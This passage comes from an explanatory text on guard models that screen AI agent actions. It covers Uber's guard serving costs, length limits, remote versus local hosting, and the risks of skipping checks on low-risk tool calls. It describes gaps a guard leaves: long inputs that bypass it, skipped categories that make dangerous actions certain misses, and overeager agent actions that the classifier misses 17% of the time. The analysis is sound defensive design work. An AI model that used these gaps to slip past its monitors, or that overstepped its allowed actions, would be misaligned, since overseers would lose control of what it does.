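Uber also reduced the computation each call needs. Its guard writes only one token, so nearly all the time goes into reading the input. About 93% of that input is instructions and policy that stay the same between calls, and the server reuses the stored values for this part, much as auto mode's second stage does. A router sends each request to a machine that already holds those values. Pal and colleagues report that the new serving system cut the time per call by about 30% compared with the general-purpose system it replaced.

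Uber's system limits the slowest cases by rejecting any input above a maximum length before the guard model reads it, which affects 2.1% of production traffic. An application that treats these rejections as blocks will turn away more messages for their length than the guard blocks by mistake, since Uber puts the guard's false-block rate below 1%. If the application lets them through instead, an attacker can avoid the guard by writing a long message. The maximum in Uber's speed tests was 4,096 tokens. An agent's history can easily exceed that, so the same limit would rarely suit a guard that reads the whole history.

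Remote services missed Uber's 100 ms target because of delays unrelated to the model's size. If the trip to the provider and back took 50 ms, it would use half of the available time, and a smaller model wouldn't shorten it. With a model on its own servers, Uber could choose the hardware, place the model near its other systems and decide which stored values to keep, none of which it could do with a remote service.

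In return, Uber has to run its own hardware, keep spare capacity for busy periods and do without models available only as a remote service. Those sacrifices may not be worthwhile for a slower agent. Uber sets its target as a fraction of the application's total response time, because users notice a delay relative to how long they are already waiting. For an agent whose main model takes 3.75 s per step, a remote check of 300 ms adds 8%. A developer might well accept that delay for a guard that makes fewer mistakes.

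### Skipping checks on low-risk actions

One way to reduce the delay is to skip some checks. Auto mode skips its classifier for file reads and for most edits inside the project. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls, 120 of which are such reads and edits. If each check takes 600 ms, skipping those 120 cuts the total delay from 120 s to 48 s. It also reduces the chance of at least one false block from 55% to 27%, assuming a false-block rate of 0.4% and independent mistakes.

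But a dangerous action in a skipped category is a certain miss, however good the guard is. If k is the share of dangerous actions that fall into the skipped categories, and m is the guard's miss rate on the rest, the overall miss rate is

k + (1 − k)m.

Auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions. If one in ten of those actions wrongly skipped the classifier, the overall miss rate would rise to about 25%. Tests of the classifier alone wouldn't show the increase, because they include only the actions it receives.

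Developers can't reliably judge a tool's risk from its name. A web request that appears only to fetch a page can carry private data in the address, so the physiotherapy assistant's clinic search may be riskier than reading a file, even though a developer might put both in the same category because they only look something up. Even when it is safe to skip the check before a file is read, the contents may still need to be checked afterward.

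A script written to a file does nothing until something runs it. Auto mode can skip checking the write more safely because its classifier checks the script's contents when the agent tries to run it. An agent without that later check would need one when it writes the file.

Anthropic says its removal of overly broad permissions is best-effort and that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". A safer default is to check every tool that the developer hasn't classified, and to skip only actions that send nothing out and that the user can easily undo. Maria's assistant would then skip the check on only one of its four tool calls, the one that reads the doctor's email. Skipping checks saves far less time for an assistant that mostly deals with other people than for a coding agent that mostly works on its own files.
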